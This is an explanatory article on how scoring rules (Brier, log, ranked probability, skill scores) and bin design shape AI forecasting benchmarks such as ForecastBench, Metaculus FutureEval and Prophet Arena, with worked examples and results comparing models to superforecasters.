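# How Scoring Rules and Bin Design Distort Benchmarks of AI Forecasting Skill

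## How a forecasting benchmark turns probabilities into a measure of skill

A forecasting benchmark tests how well people or computer systems predict future events. The organisers collect questions, ask each forecaster for a probability, wait for the outcomes, and summarise each forecaster's record as one number. Since 2024 several groups have run such tests on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Part of the appeal is that a model cannot have seen an answer such as next month's inflation figure during its training, whereas it may have seen the solutions to an old mathematics exam.

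A benchmark's final score depends partly on forecasting skill and partly on decisions the organisers made before anyone forecast anything, though people read it as a measure of skill. Those decisions are which scoring formula to apply, where to divide a range of outcomes into separate answers, how far ahead to ask, and whom to compare forecasters with. Weather services have issued and checked probability forecasts for decades and faced the same decisions, so much of the vocabulary comes from them.

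### One question, from wording to leaderboard

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions about protests in Niger. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) explain in *ForecastBench* that software generates these questions by filling in a template with data from ACLED, a database that tracks conflict and protest worldwide. Each question is whether the number of protests will rise by at least 10% over this month's figure by a given date. This threshold turns a number into a Yes or a No, so a 9% rise and a total collapse both count as No.

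The forecaster then gives eight probabilities for the same question, one for each date between 7 days and 10 years ahead. If a model gives no answer, the organisers enter 50%. Suppose a model answers 20% for the 30-day version. On the thirtieth day, the software looks up the latest ACLED figure and records the outcome as 1 for Yes or 0 for No. The penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 0.04 if protests did not rise by 10% and 0.64 if they did.

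The institute averages these penalties over all the questions, adjusts the averages because some forecasters drew harder questions than others, and ranks everyone. The ranking includes superforecasters, people who earned that label through very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Press coverage focuses mostly on the gap between them and the best model.

### Three formulas and three days of rain

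The squared penalty is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, a US Weather Bureau meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. For $N$ yes/no questions with forecast probabilities $f_i$ and outcomes $o_i$ (1 or 0),

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2 .$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

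Its main rival is the log score, which uses only $p_i$, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i .$$

A lower log score is also better, although the forecasting site Metaculus leaves out the minus sign, so higher is better in its *Scores FAQ*. The two rules treat confident mistakes differently. A forecaster who gives a 1% probability to an event that then happens scores 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. At 0.1%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log score rises to 6.9, and at 0% the log score is infinite. On yes/no questions, Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

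A bare Brier score of 0.14 is hard to judge, because an easy set of questions gives everybody a low score. The skill score sets it against the score of some simple reference forecast on the same questions:

$$\text{skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{score}}{\text{score of the reference}} .$$

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who merely equals the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number.

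Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. A forecaster gives rain a 90% chance on Monday, 60% on Tuesday and 20% on Wednesday. It rains only on Monday. The reference forecast is the town's long-run average, 30% every day.

| Day | Forecast | Rain? | Brier penalty | Log penalty | Reference, Brier | Reference, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.49 | 1.204 |
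| Tuesday | 60% | no | 0.36 | 0.916 | 0.09 | 0.357 |
| Wednesday | 20% | no | 0.04 | 0.223 | 0.09 | 0.357 |
| Average | | | 0.137 | 0.415 | 0.223 | 0.639 |

The Brier skill score is 1 − 0.137/0.223, or 0.39, which means the forecaster's error was 39% lower than the reference's. The log skill score is 0.35. If the reference is instead a constant 50% (Brier 0.25, log 0.693), the skill scores rise to 0.45 and 0.40, even though the forecasts and the weather are the same. The forecaster's advantage over the town's average also came entirely from Monday, since the forecaster did worse than that average on Tuesday and Wednesday combined.

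Organisers often rescale these numbers for their readers. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, replaced ForecastBench's headline Brier score with the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. The rain forecaster gets 63% on that scale, and a constant 50% gets 50%. The index looks like a percentage of correct answers, but it isn't one. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines its Baseline score for yes/no questions as 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5)/ln 2. The average Baseline score on such questions is 100 times the log skill score against a constant 50%, and the rain forecaster's average over the three days is 40.

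### Question types

Yes/no questions are the most common kind on these benchmarks. For example, one Metaculus question in early 2026 was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May (it was).

Some questions offer several options in no natural order, such as which team will win a basketball championship. The forecaster divides 100% among the teams. The log score stays the same, since it depends only on the probability given to the winner. For the Brier score, *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* (Li, 2025) averages the squared gaps over all the options.

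When bins are ordered, it matters how far a forecast was from the outcome. Metaculus asked where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record: first, second or third, fourth to tenth, or outside the top ten. The answer was second or third. Two forecasters might each have given that bin 10%, with one putting 80% on "first" and the other putting 80% on "outside the top ten". The first forecaster was much closer, but Metaculus ran the question as ordinary multiple choice, and the log score gives both the same penalty of 2.3. For such cases, meteorologists use the ranked probability score, which is calculated from cumulative probabilities and so gives credit for a near miss.

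Numeric questions ask for a full probability distribution instead of probabilities for bins, for instance over the average US gasoline price in April 2026, which came to $4.103 a gallon. The log score depends on the height of the forecaster's curve at the true value. On questions with whole-number answers, some bot makers submitted curves with a spike at every integer and nothing in between, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". This raised their scores without any gain in knowledge. Human entrants, who set their curves by clicking on a screen, could hardly do the same, and Metaculus now converts such questions to a discrete format when it finds them.

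### ForecastBench, FutureEval and Prophet Arena

ForecastBench has two kinds of yes/no questions. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Software generates dataset questions, like the one about Niger, by applying templates to public data on conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia. The score is a Brier Index with the difficulty correction. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, shows the overall score and separate scores for dataset and market questions.

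FutureEval is Metaculus's programme for AI forecasters. Its main event is a bot tournament held every four months, and according to Metaculus's *FutureEval*, the company also ranks plain models using one fixed prompt. In spring 2026, the tournament questions were 56% yes/no, 31% numeric and 13% multiple choice. Bots earn log scores relative to one another. On about a hundred of the questions, Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals chosen for their track records.

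Prophet Arena takes its questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) split each event into yes/no markets, for example one per team in a championship, and give every model the same news and market prices. They average the Brier score within each event and then across events, so an event with a hundred markets counts the same as an event with one. They use the market price as the reference.

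The Prophet Arena figures from October 2025 show how much the choice of baseline matters. Over 1,367 events, three quarters of them in sports, GPT-5 (OpenAI's flagship at the time) had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187. GPT-5's skill score is therefore 0.26 against a constant 50% forecast and 0.016 against the market. Both Brier scores have margins of ±0.006, so the skill score against the market is not distinguishable from zero. Yang and colleagues also calculated that a bettor who staked a dollar on every market based on GPT-5's forecasts would have got back about 94 cents per dollar.

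### Where models stand against the best humans

The claim that models have caught up dates from July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top entry came from the company Cassi AI. A test of whether it was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that two equally good forecasters would show a gap at least that large 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind ranged from 0.14 to 0.16. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, and 17 entries ranked above that median in a preliminary ranking of dataset questions.

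The institute had reason to say "likely". It last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so the human side of the comparison is a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, along with ForecastBench's first questions that ask for quantiles instead of a Yes or No. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, also argued in *Not So Fast* that nobody has checked whether the top systems forecast independently or just repackage market prices.

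Metaculus polls its professionals again each round. On 1 December 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that they had beaten the bot team by 0.26 points per question. For a question that settles Yes, the score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability). If the bots give Yes a 60% probability and the professionals give it 70%, the bots score −15 if the question settles Yes and +29 if it settles No. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the eventual outcome 82% as much probability as the professionals did (or 82% of the curve's height, on numeric questions). The last column gives this percentage for every round.

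| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 | 99.7% |

Nearly all of the narrowing of the gap happened between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. The summer gap is so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much in over 93% of such rounds. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. The bot team's score also depends on which bots are included. All 274 bots pooled together scored −12.08.

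Both near-ties depend on design choices, and Metaculus's breakdown of its spring round suggests how much those choices can matter. The bots trailed the professionals by 2.51 points on yes/no questions and by 5.02 on multiple choice, but led by 3.47 on numeric questions. The bots might well have won a tournament with more numeric questions, though Metaculus warns that the samples are small. The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, so a leaderboard that counted wins would have shown a comfortable human victory. The average log score showed almost no human lead because the bots' wins were often bigger.

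When ForecastBench switched from the Brier score to the Brier Index, every rank stayed the same, but the projected date of parity moved from March to May 2027. The date moved because Kučinskas and colleagues had fitted a straight line to the trend on each scale, and a straight line on one scale is curved on the other.

Other choices are harder to see from a leaderboard. Scoring rules differ in whether they reward honest probabilities and whether they give credit for near misses among ordered bins. Benchmark designers also choose the number of bins and their cut-points, or the single threshold that stands in for a numeric forecast. Most questions may resolve No, as 67% of the yes/no questions in Metaculus's spring round did, and some concern events so rare that one surprise can dominate the average. Results also depend on the reference forecast, the method of adjusting for difficulty, the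 horizon, and how analysts group forecasts to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A question set may also contain fewer separate tests than it has questions. For example, a market on whether Bitcoin will be above $100,000 and another on whether it will be above $100,500 will almost always settle the same way.

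## Proper and improper scores

Under a proper scoring rule an honest report gets the best expected score, and the rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, gave the condition in a form that covers any kind of forecast. Write $S(P,Q)$ for the reward that a forecaster expects from reporting $P$ while believing $Q$. The rule is proper if

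$$S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. For penalties such as the Brier score, where lower is better, the inequality runs the other way.

### A 70% belief under three rules

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ and reports $f$. The Brier penalty will be $(1-f)^2$ with probability $p$ and $f^2$ with probability $1-p$, so the forecaster expects

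$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = f^2 - 2pf + p = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The expected Brier score is $p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$. The first term does not depend on the forecast $f$, and the second is zero when $f = p$ and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The log score is also strictly proper, because its expected penalty, $-p\ln f - (1-p)\ln(1-f)$, has its only minimum at $f = p$.

Now take the absolute error, $|f-o|$, which looks like the most natural measure of all. Its expected value is

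$$p(1-f) + (1-p)f = p + f(1-2p).$$

This is a straight line in $f$, so the best report is always at one end. For a 70% belief the line is $0.7 - 0.4f$, which gives an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. A forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 100% for any belief above 50% and 0% for any belief below it. Meteorologists call it hedging when a forecaster reports something other than their belief because the score rewards it, even when, as here, the report exaggerates the belief. Laurence Wilson (2008), of Canada's weather service, noted that linear scores like this one appeal to people because they are simple.

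An improper score can rank a worse forecast above one that matches the real chances. Suppose 100 events each have a 70% chance of happening, and 70 of them happen. One model assigns 70% to every event and another assigns 100%. The overconfident model has the better absolute error, 0.30 to 0.42, but the worse Brier score, 0.30 to 0.21 (lower is better for both). Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, argued that propriety matters for this reason, even if no forecaster tries to game the score. This argument fits language models better than the usual one, that propriety keeps forecasters honest, because a model answering a benchmark question may have no information about how it will be scored. Developers do know the formula, however, and can tune a system towards it.

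Numeric forecasts have the same problem. Bröcker and Smith showed that if the score is the forecast's probability density at the true value, the best strategy is to report a narrow spike at the most likely value. Scores that give credit for probability placed near the outcome can also be improper. US influenza forecasting contests used an improper score of this kind, which credited probability in neighbouring bins.

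A contest that uses a proper scoring rule can still reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review, notes that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score. But in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved that the site's scoring is not proper as applied. In some situations, a forecaster with correct beliefs does better by entering a probability much higher than the one they believe. They also noted that a tournament that pays only the top few places gives entrants a reason to distort their forecasts, because a small chance of finishing first can be worth more than a reliable finish in the middle.

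A proper score can still reward forecasters for skipping questions. Sempere and Lawsen showed that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. ForecastBench removes this incentive to skip by entering 50% for missing answers.

### The Brier Index

ForecastBench's headline number, the Brier Index, uses the square root of the average Brier score, so it has a milder form of the absolute-error problem. When Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the index, they wrote that it was strictly proper because it always rises when the Brier score falls. That argument fails because the average Brier score depends on outcomes the forecaster doesn't know yet, and the expected value of a square root is not the square root of the expected value.

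With a single question, the square root cancels the square and the index becomes $100 \times (1 - |f - o|)$. Maximizing it is the same as minimizing absolute error, so a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by reporting 100%.

The problem is smaller with two questions, but it remains. Suppose two independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, and the forecaster gives both the same probability.

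| What happens | Chance | Index after reporting 70% | Index after reporting 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 49% | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| One event | 42% | 46.1 | 29.3 |
| Neither event | 9% | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Expected index | | 56.4 | 61.3 |

Exaggeration pays because the square root is steepest near a perfect record. Cutting an average Brier score from 0.09 to 0 adds 30 points to the index, whereas cutting it from 0.50 to 0.41 adds less than 7. It is therefore worth gambling on a perfect record when there are only one or two questions. Over more questions a perfect record becomes unlikely, and the gain fades quickly. For independent events that all have a 70% chance, it goes like this:

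| Questions | Report with the best expected index | Expected index at that report | Expected index for an honest 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 100% | 61.3 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 87% | 57.1 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 76% | 55.4 | 55.1 |
| 10 | 72% | 54.7 | 54.6 |

When the number of questions $N$ is large and each has probability $p$, the best report is about $p + (2p-1)/(2N)$. With 200 questions, a forecaster who believes 70% should report 70.1%, a negligible difference.

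Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, spotted the mistake, and on 5 March 2026 Kučinskas and colleagues published an addendum to their post. They acknowledged a technical error, withdrew the claim of strict propriety and showed by simulation that with ten independent questions the best report is already close to the truth. They also explained that the leaderboard's order did not change because ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging the Brier scores. Taking the square root of each question's score before averaging would have ranked systems by absolute error.

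This is a good answer, but the incentive to exaggerate fades only as the number of independent questions grows. Ten markets that always settle the same way behave like a single question, and the best report is again 100%. ForecastBench asks about the same event at up to eight dates, so its effective number of questions is smaller than its count. Kučinskas and colleagues reply that the benchmark spans many domains and scores each model on hundreds of questions. Even if those amounted to only 50 independent questions, the best report for a 70% belief would be about 70.4%. The published index is therefore safe for practical purposes, though a Brier Index for a category with five questions would not be.

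### Scoring only the chosen option

Scoring can go wrong in a different way on multiple-choice questions. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 345 resolved questions, 46 of them multiple choice, on which a model forecasts from a simulated past date. For the multiple-choice questions, it records only the option the model selected and the model's confidence in that option, $c$. The Brier penalty is $(1-c)^2$ if the selected option is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a reduced version of a multiple-choice score.

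Once the model has selected an option, this rule rewards honest confidence in it, for the same reason as on a yes/no question. But the rule can also reward selecting an unlikely option. Suppose the model assigns four options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If it reports its honest confidence $c$ in whichever option it selects, its expected penalty is $c(1-c)$, which is smallest for the 10% option.

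| Option selected | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log penalty | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% favourite | 0.24 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 30% option | 0.21 | 0.61 | 30% |
| 20% option | 0.16 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 10% outsider | 0.09 | 0.33 | 10% |

The model gets its best score by selecting the answer it considers least likely and saying, correctly, that it is probably wrong.

WorldReasoner's score can put honest models in the wrong order even when they follow its instructions and select their favourite option. A model with no information about a four-option question selects any option at 25%, and its expected penalty is 0.19. A second model has correctly narrowed the field to two equally likely options. It selects one of them at 50% and gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. The better-informed model scores worse, and it would need a favourite above 75% to have a lower expected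 penalty than the uninformed one. If the models gave a probability for every option and the score added up the squared gaps over all four, the uninformed model would get 0.75 and the informed one 0.50, which is the right order.

Chi and colleagues report accuracy beside these scores and use it as their main measure of outcomes. Accuracy exposes the problem, since the ignorant model is right a quarter of the time and the informed one half the time. Multiple-choice questions are also a small share of the set. Still, comparing models by Brier scores alone can mislead, because some of the questions reward vague answers. Asking for a probability for each option would be an easy fix.

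### Skill scores and hedging

A skill score divides a forecast's error by the reference forecast's error, which usually depends on the outcome. This dependence is enough to make a proper score improper, whereas dividing by a constant would do no harm.

In the earlier example of the town, the reference always gives rain a 30% chance, so its Brier penalty is 0.49 on a wet day and 0.09 on a dry one. If an organiser calculates a skill score for each day and then averages the scores, an error on a dry day counts more than five times as much as an equal error on a wet day, because the organiser divides it by 0.09 instead of 0.49. A forecaster who also believes the chance is 30% gets a skill score of 0 by reporting it, but can expect 0.43 by reporting 7%, despite having no more information than the reference. Adding more days doesn't help, because the incentive to report 7% is the same every day.

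The standard method is to average first and divide once, as in the rain example earlier. With this method, the incentive to misreport does fade as the number of questions grows. Suppose the reference is the sample's own base rate, the share $k$ of questions that turned out Yes. Its Brier score is $k(1-k)$, so sets with very few Yes outcomes have a small denominator, and errors in those sets weigh more. A forecaster who believes each question has a 30% chance of Yes therefore does best by reporting slightly less. With ten independent questions, the best report is about 27%, leaving out sets where every answer is the same, because the skill score is undefined there. For larger sets it is roughly $p + (2p-1)/N$, which gives 29.6% for 100 questions and 29.96% for 1,000. This distortion is twice that of the Brier Index, but still negligible on a benchmark with hundreds of independent questions.

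The meteorologist Allan Murphy analysed this kind of hedging in 1973. As Gneiting and Raftery recount, he found that the Brier skill score is asymptotically proper, meaning that the benefit of hedging disappears as the number of independent forecasts grows. Gneiting and Raftery criticise a 2004 paper for claiming that the score is proper without this qualification, a claim they say rests on unjustified approximations.

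Skill scores can also be biased in small samples, even when everyone reports honestly. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) considers two forecasters of a number whose errors come from the same normal distribution. Neither is better, so the expected skill score of one against the other should be 0. For squared error with $N$ forecasts, it is instead $1 - N/(N-2)$, which is −0.25 with ten forecasts and −0.02 with a hundred. Wheatcroft prefers the difference between the two average scores, which does not have this bias. It is sensible for a benchmark to rank systems by an average proper score and add a skill score for scale. Skill measured against a constant 50% forecast is exactly proper, because that forecast's Brier score never varies.

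### Why two proper scores can disagree

Every strictly proper score has its best expected value only when the forecast equals the true probability. Real forecasters miss that probability, and proper scores differ in how much they penalize each miss.

Proper scores differ in how heavily they penalize errors at different probabilities. People may act on a forecast when it passes a personal threshold, such as calling off a picnic if the chance of rain is over 40%. An error in the forecast hurts only those whose threshold lies between the forecast and the true probability. Gneiting and Raftery set out a theorem, due to Mark Schervish, that a proper yes/no score is equivalent to a weighted sum of these people's losses, with some weight on each threshold $q$. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score uses the weight $1/(q(1-q))$, so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as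 much as a threshold of 50%.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose each event in a series has a 10% chance of happening, and forecaster A always says 1% while forecaster B always says 25%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| The true 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| A: 1% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| B: 25% | 0.113 | 0.398 |

A has the better Brier score and B has the better log score. These are long-run averages, so more data would not resolve the disagreement. Which forecaster is better depends on how people use the forecasts. A's forecasts are a poor guide for someone who buys insurance against 5% risks, while B's are a poor guide for someone who acts only on risks above 20%.

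In WorldReasoner, Chi and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the same 108 questions twice, once with search limited to articles from before a simulated date and once with live access to the web, which they treat as an upper bound. Live access raised its accuracy from 72% to 88% and improved its Brier score from 0.203 to 0.115, but its log score (lower is better) worsened from 0.671 to 1.774. A model that is right 88% of the time can have a log score that high only if it gave the truth almost no probability in some of its misses. A reader who saw only the log score would conclude that web access made the model's forecasts much worse, while one who saw only the Brier score would miss how overconfident some of the remaining mistakes were. A floor on probabilities, such as Metaculus's 0.1%, would have capped the penalty for each miss at 6.9, so the log score also depends on a setting that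 most readers never see.

One argument Bröcker and Smith give for the log score is that, for numeric forecasts, it is essentially the only smooth proper score that is local, meaning that it ignores how the forecaster spread probability over outcomes that didn't happen. They would still use another score for forecasters who insist on giving 0% to events that occur.

### One model trained on five proper scores

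If proper scores differ only in how they penalize errors, training models with different ones might still produce different forecasters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) tested this by training five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes/no questions taken from news events. The copies differed only in the scoring rule used as the reward. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability. The training software scored them against the known outcome and made the model more likely to produce answers that scored better than the average of the eight.

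Besides the Brier and log scores, Turtel and colleagues used three less common rules. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{f^2 + (1-f)^2}$. The two beta scores apply the threshold idea directly. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight near 50%. All five rules are strictly proper.

The researchers then asked each copy 965 new questions, five times each, and scored the answers with every rule. The rows of this table show which reward each copy trained on, and lower is better throughout.

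| Reward in training | Brier score | Log score | Beta(2,8) score | Beta(8,8) score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.0993 | 0.1093 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.0996 | 0.1078 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.1017 | 0.1094 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.1003 | 0.1107 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.1093 | 0.1113 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1067 | 0.1297 |

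For comparison, a constant forecast of 28.5%, the share of new questions that resolved Yes, would have a Brier score of 0.204. The Brier-trained copy improved on the untrained model by 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.031.

Training on a score did not always produce the best result on that score. The Brier-trained copy has the best Brier score and the log-trained copy has the best log score, but the copy trained on Beta(8,8) has the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five trained copies. That copy is better than the untrained model by the Brier and log scores but worse by the Beta(2,8) score, so on a benchmark that used Beta(2,8), this training would have appeared harmful.

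The top two places are even less certain. When Turtel and colleagues scored only one answer per question, the Beta(2,8)-trained copy had the best Brier and log scores. They also repeated the training three times each for the Brier and log rewards, changing only the random seed. The log-trained copies had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 to 0.1662, reversing the original result. The three Brier-trained copies ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread about ten times the 0.0005 gap between the two in the first comparison.

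One difference did persist across the repeats. Turtel and colleagues fitted a statistical model that splits forecasting error into bias (probabilities too high or too low overall), noise (random scatter) and information (how much the forecasts reflect what will happen). The Brier-trained copies had more information, while the log-trained copies had less bias and less noise. Each of these differences had a probability above 99.9% under the fitted model. A developer who averages many forecasts might prefer Brier training, since averaging reduces noise, while someone acting on single forecasts might prefer log training. The evidence comes from one base model, one set of questions and one group of training settings, which the researchers did not tune separately for each reward.

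## Scoring forecasts over ordered bins

Many benchmark questions have ordered answers, such as inflation ranges, case counts or a month's rank in the temperature records. An organiser can score the bins as unrelated options, like the teams in a championship, or take their order into account. Strictly proper scores of both kinds exist, so either approach can reward honest forecasts, but they differ in how they treat forecasts that miss.

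### Two forecasts of inflation

Suppose a question offers five bins for next year's inflation: below 2%, 2–2.5%, 2.5–3%, 3–3.5%, and 3.5% or more. Inflation turns out to be 3.2%, which is in bin 4. Forecaster A put 60% on bin 3 and 40% on bin 4. Forecaster B put 60% on bin 1 and 40% on bin 4.

The log score uses only the probability on the right bin, which was 40% for both forecasters, so both get 0.92. The multi-option Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the bins. Each forecaster put 0.6 on a wrong bin and fell 0.6 short on the right one, so both get 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. Reordering the bins would change neither score.

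Most people would say A came closer. The ranked probability score (RPS) captures this by replacing the five bins with four yes/no questions, one for each cut-point, and adding up their Brier penalties.

| Will inflation be... | Answer | A's probability | B's probability | A's penalty | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2%? | no | 0% | 60% | 0 | 0.36 |
| below 2.5%? | no | 0% | 60% | 0 | 0.36 |
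| below 3%? | no | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| below 3.5%? | yes | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| RPS | | | | 0.36 | 1.08 |

Forecast A put 60% of its probability one bin away from the correct bin, and forecast B put 60% three bins away. The score adds the same penalty for each cut-point in between, so B's penalty is three times as large.

### From the Brier score to the RPS and the CRPS

For $K$ ordered bins with forecast probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, let $F_k = p_1 + \dots + p_k$ be the probability of landing in bin $k$ or lower. Let $O_k$ be 1 if the outcome did land there and 0 if not. Then

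$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (F_k - O_k)^2 .$$

Some organisers divide by $K-1$, which turns the sum into an average. With two bins there is only one cut-point, so the RPS is the ordinary Brier score.

The RPS is strictly proper because it adds up the Brier scores at each cut-point. If a forecaster believes the cumulative probabilities are $Q_k$ but reports $F_k$, the expected penalty at each cut-point is $(F_k - Q_k)^2 + Q_k(1-Q_k)$. The total is smallest only when every $F_k$ equals $Q_k$, which means the forecaster reports the believed probability for every bin.

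For a numeric outcome there is no need to stop at five bins. Cut the range into bins of width $\Delta$, multiply the RPS by $\Delta$ so that the sum doesn't grow with the number of bins, and let $\Delta$ shrink to zero. The limit is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2 \, dx .$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $x$, $y$ is the actual outcome, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 when $y \le x$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one number, the CRPS equals the distance between that number and $y$.

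Take the gasoline question, where the answer was $4.103 a gallon. These are the scores for some forecasts that spread probability evenly over a range:

| Forecast | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Even between $3.90 and $4.30 | 3.3 cents | finite |
| Even between $3.50 and $4.70 | 10.0 cents | finite, but worse |
| Even between $4.20 and $4.30 | 13.0 cents | infinite |

The third forecaster missed by about ten cents. The CRPS penalizes that slightly more than a very vague forecast, while the log score penalizes it extremely heavily.

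Forecasters who report more precision than they believe they have should expect a worse CRPS. A forecaster who believes in the even 40-cent spread expects a CRPS of 6.7 cents from reporting it and 10 cents from reporting only its midpoint. The "porcupine" curves that raised bots' log scores on Metaculus would gain little under the CRPS, because moving probability to the nearest whole number hardly changes the cumulative curve.

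### Epstein, Murphy and seasonal climate forecasts

The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced the RPS in 1969, starting from utility theory, the study of how people value outcomes. Allan Murphy showed the same year that it was strictly proper, and in 1970 he recommended using it at least alongside the Brier score when categories have an order. *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014), a talk to the American Meteorological Society, credits its later importance to ensemble forecasting. In this method, weather centres run a model many times from slightly different starting points and count how often each outcome appears, which gives them probabilities for almost any variable the model predicts.

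Seasonal climate forecasting suits the RPS well. Outlooks commonly give the chances that the next three months will be below, near or above normal, with cut-points that put a third of past years in each category. Forecasters then compare the outlook's RPS with that of a reference forecast such as climatology, which here gives each category a one-third chance. *Comment on "The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores"* (Tippett, 2008) describes this comparison.

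Suppose an outlook gives 20% to below normal, 30% to near normal and 50% to above normal, and those are the true chances. Its expected RPS is 0.41, against 0.456 for climatology, so its long-run skill score is only 0.10. Climate forecasters are used to skill scores this small, but a reader of an AI leaderboard might mistake one for failure.

Estimating bin probabilities by counting model runs also adds error. If each run is an independent draw from the correct distribution, using $n$ runs adds $F_k(1-F_k)/n$ to the expected penalty at each cut-point. With ten runs and three equally likely categories, the expected RPS rises from 0.444 to 0.489, which gives a model that samples from the correct distribution a skill score of −0.10. Climate researchers devised "discrete" versions of the skill score to remove this bias, and Tippett's note comments on them. Turning ten sampled answers from a language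 model into bin probabilities adds the same error.

### Football and the case for near misses

The argument over whether near misses deserve credit has been liveliest in football forecasting. In *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, Constantinou and Fenton (2012) point out that a guess of 9 is no better than a guess of 49 when the winning lottery number is 10, but is clearly better when guessing tomorrow's temperature and it turns out to be 10 degrees. They treat football results like temperatures because one goal can turn a one-goal home lead into a draw, and it takes a second to produce an away win.

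Constantinou and Fenton made up five football matches, each with two forecasts and a result, and said which forecast ought to score better. The ranked probability score (RPS) gave the better score to their preferred forecast in all five matches, but none of the rules from nine earlier football studies did. Their most contentious match ends in a home win. One forecast gives 50% to a home win, 45% to a draw and 5% to an away win, and the other gives 55%, 10% and 35%. Constantinou and Fenton prefer the first, even though it gave less probability to the actual result, because of a gambler who wants to bet that the home team won't lose. That bet wins, and the first forecast gave it a 95% chance, compared with 65% for the second.

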